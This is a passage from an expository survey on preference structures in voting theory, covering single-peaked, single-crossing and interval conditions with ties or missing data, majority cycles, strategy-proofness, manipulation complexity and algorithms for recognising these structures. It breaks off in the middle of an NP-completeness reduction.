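Sometimes we know only part of a ballot, perhaps because a voter has not formed an opinion of every candidate. Terzopoulou and colleagues ask whether some way of filling in the missing entries gives the ballots a particular structure, and whether every way does. Besides the interval conditions, they consider nested ballots and partitions. Ballots are nested if, of any two approved sets, one contains the other. They form a partition if any two approved sets are identical or disjoint, every agent approves at least one option, and every option is approved by at least one agent.

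| Structure | Forbidden patterns | Does some filling work? | Does every filling work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| Partition | 1, plus the "at least one approval" rule | polynomial | polynomial |
| Voter extremal interval | 5 | polynomial | polynomial |
| Voter interval | infinitely many | NP-complete | left open |

The results also hold for the corresponding conditions on an order of the options. Deciding whether partly known ballots can satisfy candidate interval is NP-complete. Such ballots are two-level versions of the local weak orders in the last section, with the blanks as isolated options, and the hard part is again finding the axis.

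Nested ballots are easier because one known answer often determines another. Terzopoulou, Karpov and Obraztsova (2020), in a short summary of the same work, use this example:

| Agent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | ? | no |
| 2 | ? | no | ? |
| 3 | ? | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | ? |

The only forbidden pattern is two agents who each approve something that the other disapproves. Agent 1 approves a and agent 4 does not, so agent 1 must approve everything that agent 4 approves. Agent 4 approves b, so agent 1 does too, and agent 1 disapproves c, so agent 4 does too. Agent 3 approves c and agent 1 does not, so agent 3 must approve everything that agent 1 approves, including a. Agent 2 disapproves b, which agents 1 and 4 approve, so it must also disapprove c, as agent 1 does, and a, as agent 4 does. The approved sets are then {a, b, c} for agent 3, {a, b} for agent 1, {b} for agent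 4 and the empty set for agent 2.

A profile is voter extremal interval exactly when we can make it nested by flipping some of the options, that is, by swapping "yes" and "no" for them. For any two options a and b, if one agent approves only a and another only b, we must flip exactly one of the two options. If one agent approves both and another approves neither, we must flip both or neither. The algorithm applies these constraints until it finds a contradiction or determines which options to flip. If it finds no contradiction, it flips those options and solves the nested problem.

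### Recovering rankings from approvals

Elkind and Lackner left open whether possibly single-crossing ballots can be recognised in polynomial time. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that they can. They assume that each agent strictly ranks all the options and approves everything above its own cut-off, and that the ballots have no blanks. Their algorithm finds an ordering of the agents and a single-crossing profile of rankings that could have produced the ballots, or reports that none exists. They later learned that V. L. Beresnev and A. I. Davydov had proposed a solution in 1979, in a Russian paper on where to locate plants, but Russian-speaking experts think its argument is probably missing steps.

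The main task is to find the row of agents. Copying the nearest strict opinion, as in the section on single-crossing with ties, then gives the rankings. Whenever agents i and k approve a but not b, and agent j approves b but not a, j must not stand between i and k. Deciding whether any row satisfies an arbitrary list of such constraints is NP-hard, so the algorithm has to use the fact that these constraints come from approval ballots.

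Each constraint means that i stands before j exactly when k does. The algorithm uses these constraints to group the choices of who stands before whom, so that fixing one choice in a group fixes the rest. If a group contains both "i before j" and "j before i", or forces a cycle by itself, no row satisfies the constraints. For general constraints, separate groups could still form a cycle together, and we might have to try every combination. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that for approval ballots some combination always avoids a cycle, and that we can find it in polynomial time. Part of their proof uses a computer program to check cases.

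Four agents in a ring show how the constraints can conflict:

- Agent 1 approves a and d.
- Agent 2 approves a and b.
- Agent 3 approves b and c.
- Agent 4 approves c and d.

Agents 2 and 3 approve b but not d, while agent 1 approves d but not b, so agent 1 cannot stand between them. Comparing a with c shows that agent 1 cannot stand between agents 3 and 4 either. So agents 2, 3 and 4 are all on the same side of agent 1, which puts agent 1 at an end of the row. By symmetry, every agent must be at an end, which is impossible with four agents.

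The same happens in any larger ring, but removing a single agent or option makes the ballots possibly single-crossing. So there are infinitely many forbidden patterns, whereas strict single-crossing rankings have only two.

The algorithm recovers a possible set of rankings, which may not be the true one. Even the agents' order in the row may be uncertain, unlike when they have different strict rankings. For the ballots {a}, {a, b} and {b, c}, Elkind and Lackner note that any row with the third agent at an end works. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for ballots with three levels. Their proof fails in that case, but they found no ballots on which the algorithm fails.

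When no axis fits the ballots exactly, we can still look for one that comes close. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) compares methods for finding such an axis, and its experiments suggest that approvals may give better axes than rankings.

### Conditions that include both kinds of interval

More recent work uses conditions that cover both candidate interval and voter interval. In a voter-candidate interval profile, every agent and every option has an interval on a line, and an agent approves an option when their intervals meet. This becomes candidate interval if the options' intervals are single points, and voter interval if the agents' are. Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* that an existing condition, linear consistency, is strictly more general. *Selecting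 Interlacing Committees* (2025) had called voter-candidate interval the most general one-dimensional condition on approvals in the literature.

Linear consistency requires an order of the agents and an order of the options such that, if agent i comes before j, option a comes before b, i approves b, and j approves a, then i also approves a. An agent who approves b but not a therefore cannot come before one who approves a but not b, so every linearly consistent profile is possibly single-crossing.

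The ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} show that the converse fails. Each agent disapproves of one option that the other two approve. Linear consistency allows this only if the agent is last in the order of agents or the option is last in the order of options, so at most two of the three disapprovals can be allowed.

These distinctions matter for choosing committees. Under proportional approval voting, an agent contributes 1 point for the first committee member it approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. Finding that committee is NP-hard in general, and Elkind and Lackner conjectured that it remains so under both candidate interval and voter interval. Dominik Peters disproved the conjecture for candidate interval in 2018, and two groups independently disproved it for voter interval in 2026. Avramidis and colleagues gave an algorithm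 that also covers all linearly consistent profiles. Manurangsi and Sornat developed the proof in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (2026) in collaboration with AI.

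## Which voting results survive ties?

Single-peaked preferences became important in voting theory because of two results about strict rankings. When voters have such preferences, majority cycles never occur, and there is a voting rule under which no voter gains by lying. If voters may be indifferent between options, whether the first result holds depends on where the definition of single-peakedness allows ties. The second result holds under every definition, but the rule may then choose an option even when another available option is at least as good for every voter.

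### What strict rankings guarantee

One option beats another if more agents strictly prefer it than strictly prefer the other, so agents who are indifferent count for neither side. An option that nothing beats is called a weak Condorcet winner, or unbeaten. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that there may be no such option. If three agents have the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Elkind and colleagues regard these cycles as the main source of paradoxes in voting.

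Single-peaked rankings rule out majority cycles. Suppose five flatmates vote on a thermostat setting, and their favourites are 17, 18, 20, 21 and 24 degrees. The flatmates with favourites of 17, 18 and 20 prefer 20 to any higher setting, and those with favourites of 20, 21 and 24 prefer it to any lower one. So 20, the median favourite, beats every other setting. With an even number of agents there can be two medians, and both are unbeaten.

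The same argument applies to any smaller set of settings, because single-peaked rankings stay single-peaked when we remove settings. Every set therefore has a member that no other member beats, so there are no cycles.

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no agent can get a better outcome by misreporting its ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if agents can have any ranking and at least three options can win, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. If rankings are single-peaked, choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof. The flatmate who wants 24 degrees could claim to want 30, but the median would stay at 20. Claiming to want less than 20 could only lower it.

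Hervé Moulin's *Generalized Condorcet-winners for single peaked and single-plateau preferences* (1984) studies a larger family of rules, which add fixed ballots to the agents' own. The number of fixed ballots is one less than the number of agents. With three agents, placing one fixed ballot at each end of the axis gives the ordinary median, and placing both at the left end gives the leftmost of the agents' favourites. The paper characterises the family by versions of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the principle that a choice should not depend on options not under consideration.

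### Plateaus keep majorities free of cycles

Black's and Arrow's definitions and the single-plateaued condition all prevent majority cycles. A construction that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use to study manipulation also shows why. It replaces each agent with two copies, one breaking every tie in favour of the option further left and the other in favour of the option further right. On the axis a ◁ b ◁ c ◁ d ◁ e, the ranking b ~ c ~ d ≻ a ~ e becomes b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ e and d ≻ c ≻ b ≻ e ≻ a.

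Suppose we replace each single-plateaued agent with two copies that have strict rankings, one breaking every tie in favor of the option further left on the axis and the other in favor of the option further right. Both copies are single-peaked, because the agent has ties only among its best options or between options on opposite sides of them. The copies cancel out on any pair the agent was indifferent about and agree on every other pair, so every margin of victory doubles and the same options beat one another as before. Since the new profile consists of strict single-peaked rankings, the relation "beats" has no cycles and is transitive, and the same holds for the original profile.

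Majority ties need not be transitive. For example, the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b are single-peaked on b ◁ a ◁ c. If one agent holds each ranking, b ties with c and c ties with a, but a beats b. Arrow proved in 1951 that with an odd number of agents, the whole majority relation is transitive, ties included, under his definition of single-peaked preferences and so under Black's. Single-plateaued preferences lose this guarantee, because adding a third agent who is indifferent between a, b and c makes the number of agents odd without changing any majority comparison.

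Peter Fishburn extended Black's median result to single-plateaued preferences in 1973. With plateaus, the unbeaten options are among the medians, but an option can be a median in a reasonable sense and still lose. Suppose two agents are indifferent between a and b, and a third prefers b. Option a is among the best for two of the three agents, so it is a median of the agents' best options, but it loses to b by one vote to none.

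### Fishburn's cycle

Possibly single-peaked preferences also allow ties between options on the same side of the peak, and these are enough to create a cycle. Fitzsimmons and Lackner reproduce this profile from Fishburn's book:

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | b ≻ a ≻ c |
| 2 and 3 | c ≻ b ≻ a |
| 4 and 5 | a ≻ b ~ c |

The votes on the three pairs are as follows:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Indifferent | Winner |
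|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | none | a, by 3 to 2 |
| c and b | 2, 3 | 1 | 4, 5 | c, by 2 to 1 |
| b and a | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | none | b, by 3 to 2 |

So a beats c, c beats b and b beats a. If the group votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the outcome. The final winner is c if the first vote is between a and b, a if it is between b and c, and b if it is between a and c.

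None of the five rankings has a valley on the axis a ◁ b ◁ c, so the profile is possibly single-peaked. The copying device fails because agents 4 and 5 have a tie between two options to the right of their favourite. The copy that favours options further right would rank a ≻ c ≻ b, which has a valley at b.

Agents 4 and 5 might be flatmates who want the coolest of three temperature settings and find the other two equally unbearable. They might also be swimmers in Cantala's model of outside options, who would use a pool at site a but stay at home if it were built at b or c. Cantala gives a profile of this kind in which every option is beaten by another. Barberà and Moreno call outside options a very important source of breakdown in majority voting.

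The cycle is real if agents 4 and 5 really are indifferent, but if the ties are gaps in our information about single-peaked agents, the cycle is an artefact and b is the true majority winner. One agent ranks a last and another ranks c last, so a ◁ b ◁ c is the only possible axis, up to reversal. For the rankings to be single-peaked once the ties are broken, agents 4 and 5 must prefer b to c, and b then beats both other options by three votes to two.

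A stricter standard of majority also removes the cycle. Suppose one option beats another only if more than half of all agents prefer it, counting indifferent agents in the total. Then c no longer beats b, because only two of the five agents prefer c to b, and b is unbeaten.

This works for every possibly single-peaked profile. Let m be a median of the agents' leftmost best options. Agents whose leftmost best option is m or further left never strictly prefer an option to the right of m over m, and agents whose leftmost best option is m or further right never strictly prefer an option to the left of m over m. Each group includes at least half the agents, so no more than half strictly prefer any other option to m. As before, the argument applies to every smaller set of options, so there are no cycles. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks proved a more general version in 1999.

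Transitivity still fails under the stricter standard. In Fishburn's profile, b beats a and a beats c, but b does not beat c. Indifference counts as a vote for neither option under this standard, so c does not beat b either, even though twice as many agents prefer c to b as prefer b to c.

### The median agent

Fishburn's profile also shows what a possibly single-crossing profile can lack. If agents 4 and 5 break their ties in favour of b, the row 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 has these rankings:

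- Agents 4 and 5: a ≻ b ≻ c
- Agent 1: b ≻ a ≻ c
- Agents 2 and 3: c ≻ b ≻ a

The preference between each pair of options switches once, so the original profile is possibly single-crossing. It is not tie-sensitive single-crossing. Agents 4 and 5 are indifferent between b and c, so they would have to stand between agent 1 and agents 2 and 3. But they are also the only agents who prefer a to b, so they must be together at one end of the row.

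The tie-sensitive condition prevents cycles because a majority shares the median agent's strict preferences. Suppose the number of agents is odd and the median agent, who is in the middle of the row, strictly prefers x to y. The agents who prefer x to y form a block at one end of the row. This block includes the median agent, so it contains more than half of the agents, and x beats y. If the median agent has a single favourite, that option beats all the others.

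In Fishburn's profile, the median agent is agent 1, who prefers b to c. Agents 4 and 5 are on the side of the row where b's supporters should be, but they are indifferent between b and c. Only agent 1 votes for b, while agents 2 and 3 vote for c, so c wins by two votes to one.

If the median agent has several favourites, the other agents decide between them. In Barberà and Moreno's example from the section on single-crossing, the rankings are x ≻ y ≻ z, x ~ y ≻ z and z ≻ x ~ y. The median agent is indifferent between x and y, and x beats y by one vote to none. So with ties, a best option of the median agent can lose, although Barberà and Moreno say that the winners coincide with the median agent's best options. Some best option of the median agent is still unbeaten. Paul Rothstein proved in 1990 that "beats" is transitive for all tie-sensitive profiles.

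### Honest voting is easier to preserve

Strategy-proofness survives even under the widest definition of single-peakedness. The bottom-up procedure described earlier turns any possibly single-peaked ranking into a strict single-peaked one on the same axis, without using the other agents' rankings. We can apply it to every reported ranking and then choose the median favourite.

Nobody can gain by lying. Suppose an agent's honest report leads to outcome x and a lie would lead to y. The median rule is strategy-proof for strict rankings, so x is at least as high as y in the agent's true ranking once its ties are broken. Breaking ties never reverses a strict preference, so the agent cannot strictly prefer y to x in the original ranking either.

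A similar argument works for single-crossing preferences if the permitted rankings form a fixed list that is possibly single-crossing. We break the ties in the whole list in advance so that the strict versions are single-crossing, then choose the favourite in the median agent's reported ranking.

These rules can make poor choices. When two agents are indifferent between a and b and the third prefers b, a procedure that puts the rightmost of the worst options last turns the first two agents' rankings into a ≻ b. The median favourite is then a, although b would be better for one agent and no worse for anyone. Ties do not always force this loss, because with only these two options, ordinary majority voting is also strategy-proof and chooses b. In Fishburn's profile, the median favourite is b, which loses to c, so a strategy-proof rule need not choose a majority winner.

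Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, compare what is possible under single-peaked and single-plateaued preferences when a group chooses the level of a public good between 0 and 1. One of their conditions is non-bossiness, which means that an agent can change the outcome by changing its report only if this also changes how good the outcome is for that agent.

Under Black's definition, a strategy-proof rule is non-bossy exactly when its possible outcomes form an interval. The median rule, for example, is non-bossy because an agent can be indifferent only between outcomes on opposite sides of its peak, and it cannot move the median from one side to the other. The rules that are both strategy-proof and non-bossy are the minmax rules that Moulin described in 1980, which include medians with fixed ballots.

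Under the single-plateaued condition, only rules that always choose the same outcome are non-bossy. The condition allows an agent to be indifferent between all possible levels, and under a non-bossy rule, nothing that agent reports can change the outcome. So if we start from any profile and replace the agents' preferences, one at a time, with complete indifference, the outcome never changes. Every profile must therefore give the same outcome as the one in which everybody is indifferent. The same argument shows that only constant rules satisfy Maskin monotonicity, a standard condition for designing a game whose equilibria give the desired outcome.

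Berga and Moreno therefore weaken both conditions. Under a weakly non-bossy rule, an agent cannot change the outcome by changing its report if it is indifferent between the old and new outcomes under both reports. The median of the agents' leftmost best levels satisfies this condition. If an agent moves the median from x to a higher level y by changing its report, its newly reported best levels all lie at or above y, so it strictly prefers y to x under the new report. Berga and Moreno prove that for single-plateaued agents, a rule is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy exactly when it satisfies a strict version of Maskin monotonicity. This version requires the outcome to stay the same when an agent's ranking changes, as long as everything worse than the outcome remains worse and everything tied with it becomes no better than it.

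### A condition on favourites alone

Barberà and Moreno's top monotonicity guarantees an unbeaten option by restricting mainly how agents rank one another's favourites. If everyone has a single favourite, the condition requires an axis on which agent i strictly prefers y to z whenever y is somebody's favourite and lies between i's favourite and z.

The median favourite m then beats every other option. If z is an option to the right of m, the agents whose favourite is m prefer m to z. So do the agents whose favourite is to the left of m, because m lies between their favourite and z and is itself some agent's favourite. With an odd number of agents, these two groups make up a majority. The same argument works for options to the left of m.

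If an agent has several best options, the condition applies to each of those options. Agent i may be indifferent between y and z if z is also one of the best options for i or for the agent whose best option is y. The condition must hold both for the full set of options and for every three options that are each best for someone. Barberà and Moreno prove that when it holds, an unbeaten option always exists, and every unbeaten option lies between the lowest and highest medians of the agents' best options. The 2011 version of their paper extends the median result from majority voting to a large class of voting rules.

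All single-plateaued profiles and all tie-sensitive single-crossing ones are top monotonic. So are some profiles that satisfy neither condition, such as this one from Barberà and Moreno:

- Agent 1: x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w
- Agent 2: z ≻ w ≻ y ≻ x
- Agent 3: w ≻ z ≻ x ≻ y

On the axis x ◁ y ◁ z ◁ w, agent 3's preferences have a valley at y. This doesn't violate top monotonicity because y is nobody's favourite. The median favourite is z, which beats each of the other options by two votes to one. Top monotonicity would still hold if agent 1 were indifferent between y and z, and agents 2 and 3 between x and y.

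Fishburn's profile cannot be top monotonic, since it has no unbeaten option. On the order a ◁ b ◁ c, agent 1's favourite, b, lies between agent 4's favourite, a, and option c. Top monotonicity would therefore require agent 4 to strictly prefer b to c, which agent 4 does not. A tie involving somebody's favourite can thus create a cycle, even where the same tie would be harmless if nobody liked that option best.

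Barberà and Moreno apply top monotonicity to taxes for public schools when families can pay for private ones. A family that would choose a private school prefers a tax of zero to a low tax. But if the tax is high enough to pay for good public schools, the family may switch to one and be better off than at a middling tax. Its preferences then have two peaks. The families' preferences can still be top monotonic if no family's best tax lies between the two groups of peaks, and each family ranks the nearest tax in the other group's range above those further out.

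The guarantee covers only the winner, as another of their examples shows:

- Agent 1: x ≻ y ≻ w ≻ z
- Agent 2: w ≻ z ≻ x ≻ y
- Agent 3: w ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x

Single-peaked and tie-sensitive single-crossing profiles keep their structure when options are removed, but top monotonic profiles may not. In a top monotonic profile, option w can beat all the others while x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If w withdraws, every remaining option is beaten by another. If every option is some agent's only favourite, top monotonicity reduces to single-peakedness.

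Fitzsimmons and Lackner report that testing for top monotonicity takes polynomial time for weak orders, a result of Magiera and Faliszewski from 2019. Haris Aziz proved in 2014 that the problem is NP-hard for partial orders.

### Some winners remain easy to compute

Some voting rules are hard to compute when agents can have any ranking. For strict single-peaked rankings, one shortcut is to rely on an unbeaten option, which always exists. That shortcut isn't available for possibly single-peaked preferences, but Dominik Peters's 2018 work on proportional approval voting, mentioned in the last section, shows that other committee rules, including the Chamberlin–Courant rule, also remain easy to compute for these preferences.

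Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, each agent scores the candidates in line with its ranking, giving tied candidates equal scores. A committee's value to an agent is the score of the agent's favourite member, and the rule chooses the committee of a given size with the highest total value. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 members from 50 candidates, but single-peaked preferences make it unnecessary to try them all.

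From left to right along the axis, an agent's scores for a committee's members rise or stay level up to some point, then fall or stay level. The agent's highest score therefore equals the first member's score plus all the increases from one member to the next. The committee's value is the sum of these highest scores over all agents, so it equals the total score of the first member plus a gain for each pair of neighbouring members. With 50 candidates there are only 1,225 possible pairs. We can calculate each pair's gain once, then find the best committee by extending the best shorter ones from left to right.

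Fishburn's profile is a small example. Let agents 1, 2 and 3 give 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. Agents 4 and 5 give 2 points to a and none to b or c. Option a scores 5 in total. Adding c raises the best score of agents 2 and 3 by 2 points each, so the committee {a, c} is worth 9. The committees {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 8 and 6. The ties create a majority cycle but cause no difficulty here, because an agent's score does not change between tied options and so the tie adds zero to the sum of the increases.

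Young's rule chooses the options that need the fewest agents removed to become unbeaten. In Fishburn's profile, removing agent 1 makes a unbeaten, removing agent 2 makes b unbeaten, and removing agent 4 makes c unbeaten, so all three win. Fitzsimmons and Lackner note that Young's rule also takes polynomial time for possibly single-peaked weak orders. This follows from a result by Peters and Lackner about preferences that are single-peaked on a circle.

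### The definition can decide how hard manipulation is

Even if a rule can be manipulated, it may be hard to work out how. In the usual version of the problem, some agents have already voted and a coalition wants to make a particular option win. Agents may have different weights, like shareholders with different numbers of shares. The axis is known, and the coalition's votes must be single-peaked on it under the chosen definition.

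Copeland's rule gives an option 1 point for each option it beats and, in one common version, half a point for each it ties with. The options with the most points win. Suppose the axis is p ◁ a ◁ b, and a coalition of four shareholders, with 5, 4, 4 and 3 votes, wants p to be among the winners. The other agents have cast 4 votes for a ≻ b ≻ p and 12 for b ≻ a ≻ p.

The other voters have 16 votes in total and all rank both a and b above p. The coalition also has 16 votes, so all its members must put p strictly first, which makes p tie with both a and b and gives it 1 point. If either a or b beats the other, the winner has 1.5 points and p loses, so the coalition needs a and b to tie. Since b leads a by 8 votes, exactly 8 of the coalition's 16 votes must rank a above b, and none may rank b above a.

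Under Black's definition or the single-plateaued condition, the only ranking that puts p strictly first is p ≻ a ≻ b. The coalition's 16 votes then all favour a over b, so p cannot win. Under the possibly single-peaked definition, members may also vote p ≻ a ~ b. If the shareholders with 5 and 3 votes rank a above b and the other two declare a tie between a and b, p wins.

If the shareholders had 6, 6, 3 and 1 votes, no group of them would have exactly 8, so the plan would fail. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is an NP-complete problem called Partition. The extra ranking turns a question with an immediate answer into this problem. Partition is hard only when the weights are large, because for small ones we can list every total that some group can reach.

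Menon and Larson proved NP-completeness for Copeland's rule with three candidates and top orders that are single-peaked with outside options. For top orders, this is the same as being possibly single-peaked. They found the same for elimination veto, which removes the candidate with the most last places, then repeats the count with those that remain. If several candidates are tied last on a ballot, each counts as being in last place. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra compare these results with those for the narrower definitions:

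| Rule, with three candidates | Strict, unrestricted | Strict, single-peaked | Black or single-plateaued | Top orders with outside options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Elimination veto | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

The result for elimination veto is surprising because manipulation is easy even for unrestricted strict rankings. Piotr Faliszewski and colleagues had conjectured that restricting agents to single-peaked preferences would not make natural voting rules harder to manipulate. Menon and Larson presented their result as a counterexample but acknowledged that the conjecture concerned strict rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra argue that this result depends on a nonstandard definition of single-peakedness, since the problem stays easy under Black's definition and the single-plateaued condition.

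Under those definitions, only the two outermost remaining candidates can receive last places that affect the result. A single-plateaued agent may eventually have all the remaining candidates tied, but its vote then counts equally against each. Candidates are therefore eliminated from the ends of the axis, and the reverse of the elimination order is a single-peaked ranking. If the coalition can bring about a particular elimination order, it can do so by having every member submit the reverse of that order as their ranking. For a fixed number of candidates, there are few enough orders to try them all.

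Whether easy manipulation is bad depends on one's aim. Someone who relies on computational difficulty to discourage insincere voting would prefer the definitions under which manipulation remains hard.

The complexity of manipulation can depend as much on the position of the coalition's candidate on the axis as on the definition of single-peakedness. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra study a rule for five candidates that gives 4, 3, 2, 0 and 0 points to the places on a ballot. Manipulation takes polynomial time if the coalition's candidate is in the middle of the axis, but is NP-complete if that candidate has one candidate on one side and three on the other. Both results hold for strict single-peaked rankings, for Black's definition with ties and for single-plateaued preferences.

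## How hard is it to tell whether a profile has the structure?

Many of the methods in the last section work only if we know the axis or the row of agents. Checking a proposed axis or row is usually easy, but finding one can be much harder. If we count an order and its reverse as one, ten options have about 1.8 million possible axes, and 40 agents have about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible rows.

Elkind and colleagues point out that knowing the axis also lets us learn an agent's single-peaked strict ranking of m options with m − 1 questions. We ask which of the two outermost options the agent likes less, put that option last, and repeat with the rest. Ten options take 9 questions, whereas an unrestricted ranking can require 22.

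Below, m is the number of options and n is the number of agents. A method takes O(m²n) time if its number of steps is at most some constant times m²n.

### Checking a given axis or row

To check an axis against a weak order, we read the options from left to right and make sure that the agent's preference never rises after falling. This takes O(mn) time for the whole profile. For partial orders we also have to look for u-valleys, which involve four options. Fitzsimmons and Lackner do this by examining every set of four options (210 sets if there are ten options) for every agent, which takes O(m⁴n) time.

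We can check whether a given ordering of the agents meets the tie-sensitive or the seemingly single-crossing condition in O(m²n) time, by going through the agents once for each pair of options. For weak orders, this also shows whether the profile is possibly single-crossing in that ordering. Only partial orders are difficult even when the ordering is known, because filling in the missing comparisons can force a cycle.

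### Finding an axis for weak orders

A weak order is possibly single-peaked on an axis if, for each option, the options at least as good as it form an interval. We can write these sets as rows of zeros and ones and look for a column order that makes the ones in each row consecutive. This is the consecutive-ones problem, which also arises for approval ballots.

Take two agents with these rankings:

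- Agent 1: a ~ c ≻ b ≻ d
- Agent 2: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d

Each row of the table below has a 1 under every option that the agent likes at least as much as the option named on the left:

| At least as good as | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, for agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, for agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c, for agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d, for agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, for agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
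| b, for agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, for agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d, for agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the columns in alphabetical order, agent 1's rows for a and c have a gap at b. If we reorder the columns as b, a, c, d, every row is unbroken, so b ◁ a ◁ c ◁ d is a suitable axis. Now suppose we add a third agent with the ranking b ~ c ≻ a ≻ d. For this agent's rows to be unbroken, b and c must be neighbours. For the other agents' rows to be unbroken, a must be next to both b and c. Three options on a line cannot all be next to each other, so the enlarged profile has no suitable axis.

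The table has m rows for each of the n agents and m columns in total, so it contains m²n entries. Kellogg Booth and George Lueker showed in 1976 how to solve the consecutive-ones problem in time proportional to the number of entries, so the whole test takes O(m²n) time. For 40 roommates who rank one another, the table has 64,000 entries.

Bartholdi and Trick used this method for strict rankings in 1986. Fitzsimmons extended it to weak orders, which answered the main question that Lackner's work on possibly single-peaked preferences left open. His version needs only m − 1 rows for each agent, because the row for a worst option is all ones and imposes no constraint.

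Booth and Lueker's method represents all suitable column orders at once in a data structure called a PQ-tree. In the example with two agents, the tree would represent b ◁ a ◁ c ◁ d, d ◁ b ◁ a ◁ c and their reversals. The tree takes little space even when there are far too many suitable axes to list, as when every agent is indifferent between all the options.

### Black's and single-plateaued preferences

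The narrower definitions also restrict ties. In single-plateaued preferences, two options that tie below the top must lie on opposite sides of the best options. Fitzsimmons and Lackner enforce this with three extra rows for each such pair. If x and y are tied and B is the set of options better than both, the rows have ones for:

- B and x
- B and y
- B, x and y

Suppose an agent has the ranking c ≻ b ~ d. The new rows require c to be next to both b and d, so c must lie between them. If b and d were on the same side of c, only one of them could be next to it.

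If an agent ties three or more options with each other below the top, every axis puts at least two of them on the same side of the top, so we can stop and answer no. Otherwise, each agent has at most m/2 tied pairs below the top, so the extra rows don't raise the running time above O(m²n).

For Black's definition, we first check that every agent has exactly one best option, then run the single-plateaued test. For Arrow's definition, we change only the first step, to allow two best options. Finding an axis therefore takes almost the same amount of computation under any of these definitions for weak orders, even though the choice of definition can determine whether a majority winner exists.

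### Building the axis from the outside in

A faster method is available if some agent has ranked all the options strictly. Fitzsimmons and Lackner call this agent's ranking a guiding vote. Its last option must be at one end of the axis, its second-to-last option must be at one end of the remaining positions, and so on. We can therefore place the options in order from the guiding vote's last to its first, using the other agents' rankings to decide which end each one goes to.

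A guiding vote can also be spread over several agents' rankings, as in their example:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c ~ d ≻ e
- Agent 2: a ~ b ~ c ≻ d ≻ e
- Agent 3: d ~ e ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a

No agent strictly ranks all five options, but the rankings of agents 1 and 2 together give the guiding vote a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e. Agent 1 ranks e strictly last, so e must be at an end of the axis. With e removed, agent 2 ranks d strictly last, so d must be at an end of the remaining axis. With d also removed, agent 1's ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c.

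We can put e at the right end, since reversing an axis changes nothing. If d went at the left end, a, b and c would lie between d and e, and agent 3 would have a valley because it prefers both d and e to all three. So d must go on the right, next to e.

Option c then cannot be placed on either side. If it went on the right, next to d, it would lie between b and d, and agent 3 prefers both to c. If it went on the left, a would lie between c and d, and agent 3 prefers both to a. The profile is therefore not possibly single-peaked.

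In general, an option x cannot go on the right if some agent has either of these preferences:

- It prefers both x and an option already on the left to one that we have not yet placed.
- It prefers both an option already on the right and one that we have not yet placed to x.

The rules for the left are the mirror image. If x could go on either side, Fitzsimmons and Lackner put it on the right and never need to reconsider. For each agent, the method needs to track only the best option on each side and the best and worst of those still to be placed. It therefore takes O(mn) time, matching the fastest known method for strict rankings, which Bruno Escoffier and colleagues published in 2008.

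Fitzsimmons and Lackner also have a direct method for top orders that needs no guiding vote to start with. It tries each option at the left-hand end and extends the axis to the right. Suppose the axis so far is a ◁ b ◁ c, and an agent whose favourite is c ranks c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ e above all the others. Then d and e must come next, in that order. If no agent's favourite determines what comes next, the method uses a ranking that contains both placed and unplaced options as a guiding vote for the next stretch. The method takes O(m²n) time, the same as the consecutive-ones method, but is easier to program.

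One experiment applied the consecutive-ones method to the 379 profiles of weak orders then available in PrefLib, an online library of preference data. It used a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for satisfying logical constraints, instead of Booth and Lueker's complicated procedure. The slowest test took 20.2 seconds and the median 0.02 seconds, although some profiles had more than 1,000 options or 25,000 different rankings. None of the 379 profiles was possibly single-peaked. Recognising the structure in weak orders is thus fast in practice, but one agent who departs from the pattern is enough to make a profile fail, even under the widest definition.

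### When agents leave options unranked

The consecutive-ones method requires every agent to compare every pair of options, but agents with local weak orders do not. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that deciding whether such a profile has an axis is NP-complete.

Their proof uses the Betweenness problem, which Jaroslav Opatrny showed to be NP-complete in 1979. We are given some items and a list of demands, each requiring one particular item to lie somewhere between two others. The problem is to decide whether we can put all the items in a line that meets every demand.

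Suppose we are ordering four items, and b must be between a and c, c must be between b and d, and a must be between c and d. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but the first two force the order a, b, c, d or its reverse, which violates the third. In larger problems, a conflict can involve many more requirements, so checking the requirements in small groups is not enough.

To turn a Betweenness problem into a preference profile, we treat the items as options and add two agents for each demand. If b must lie between a and c, the two agents have these rankings and leave everything else unranked:

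- a ~ b ≻ c
- b ~ c ≻ a

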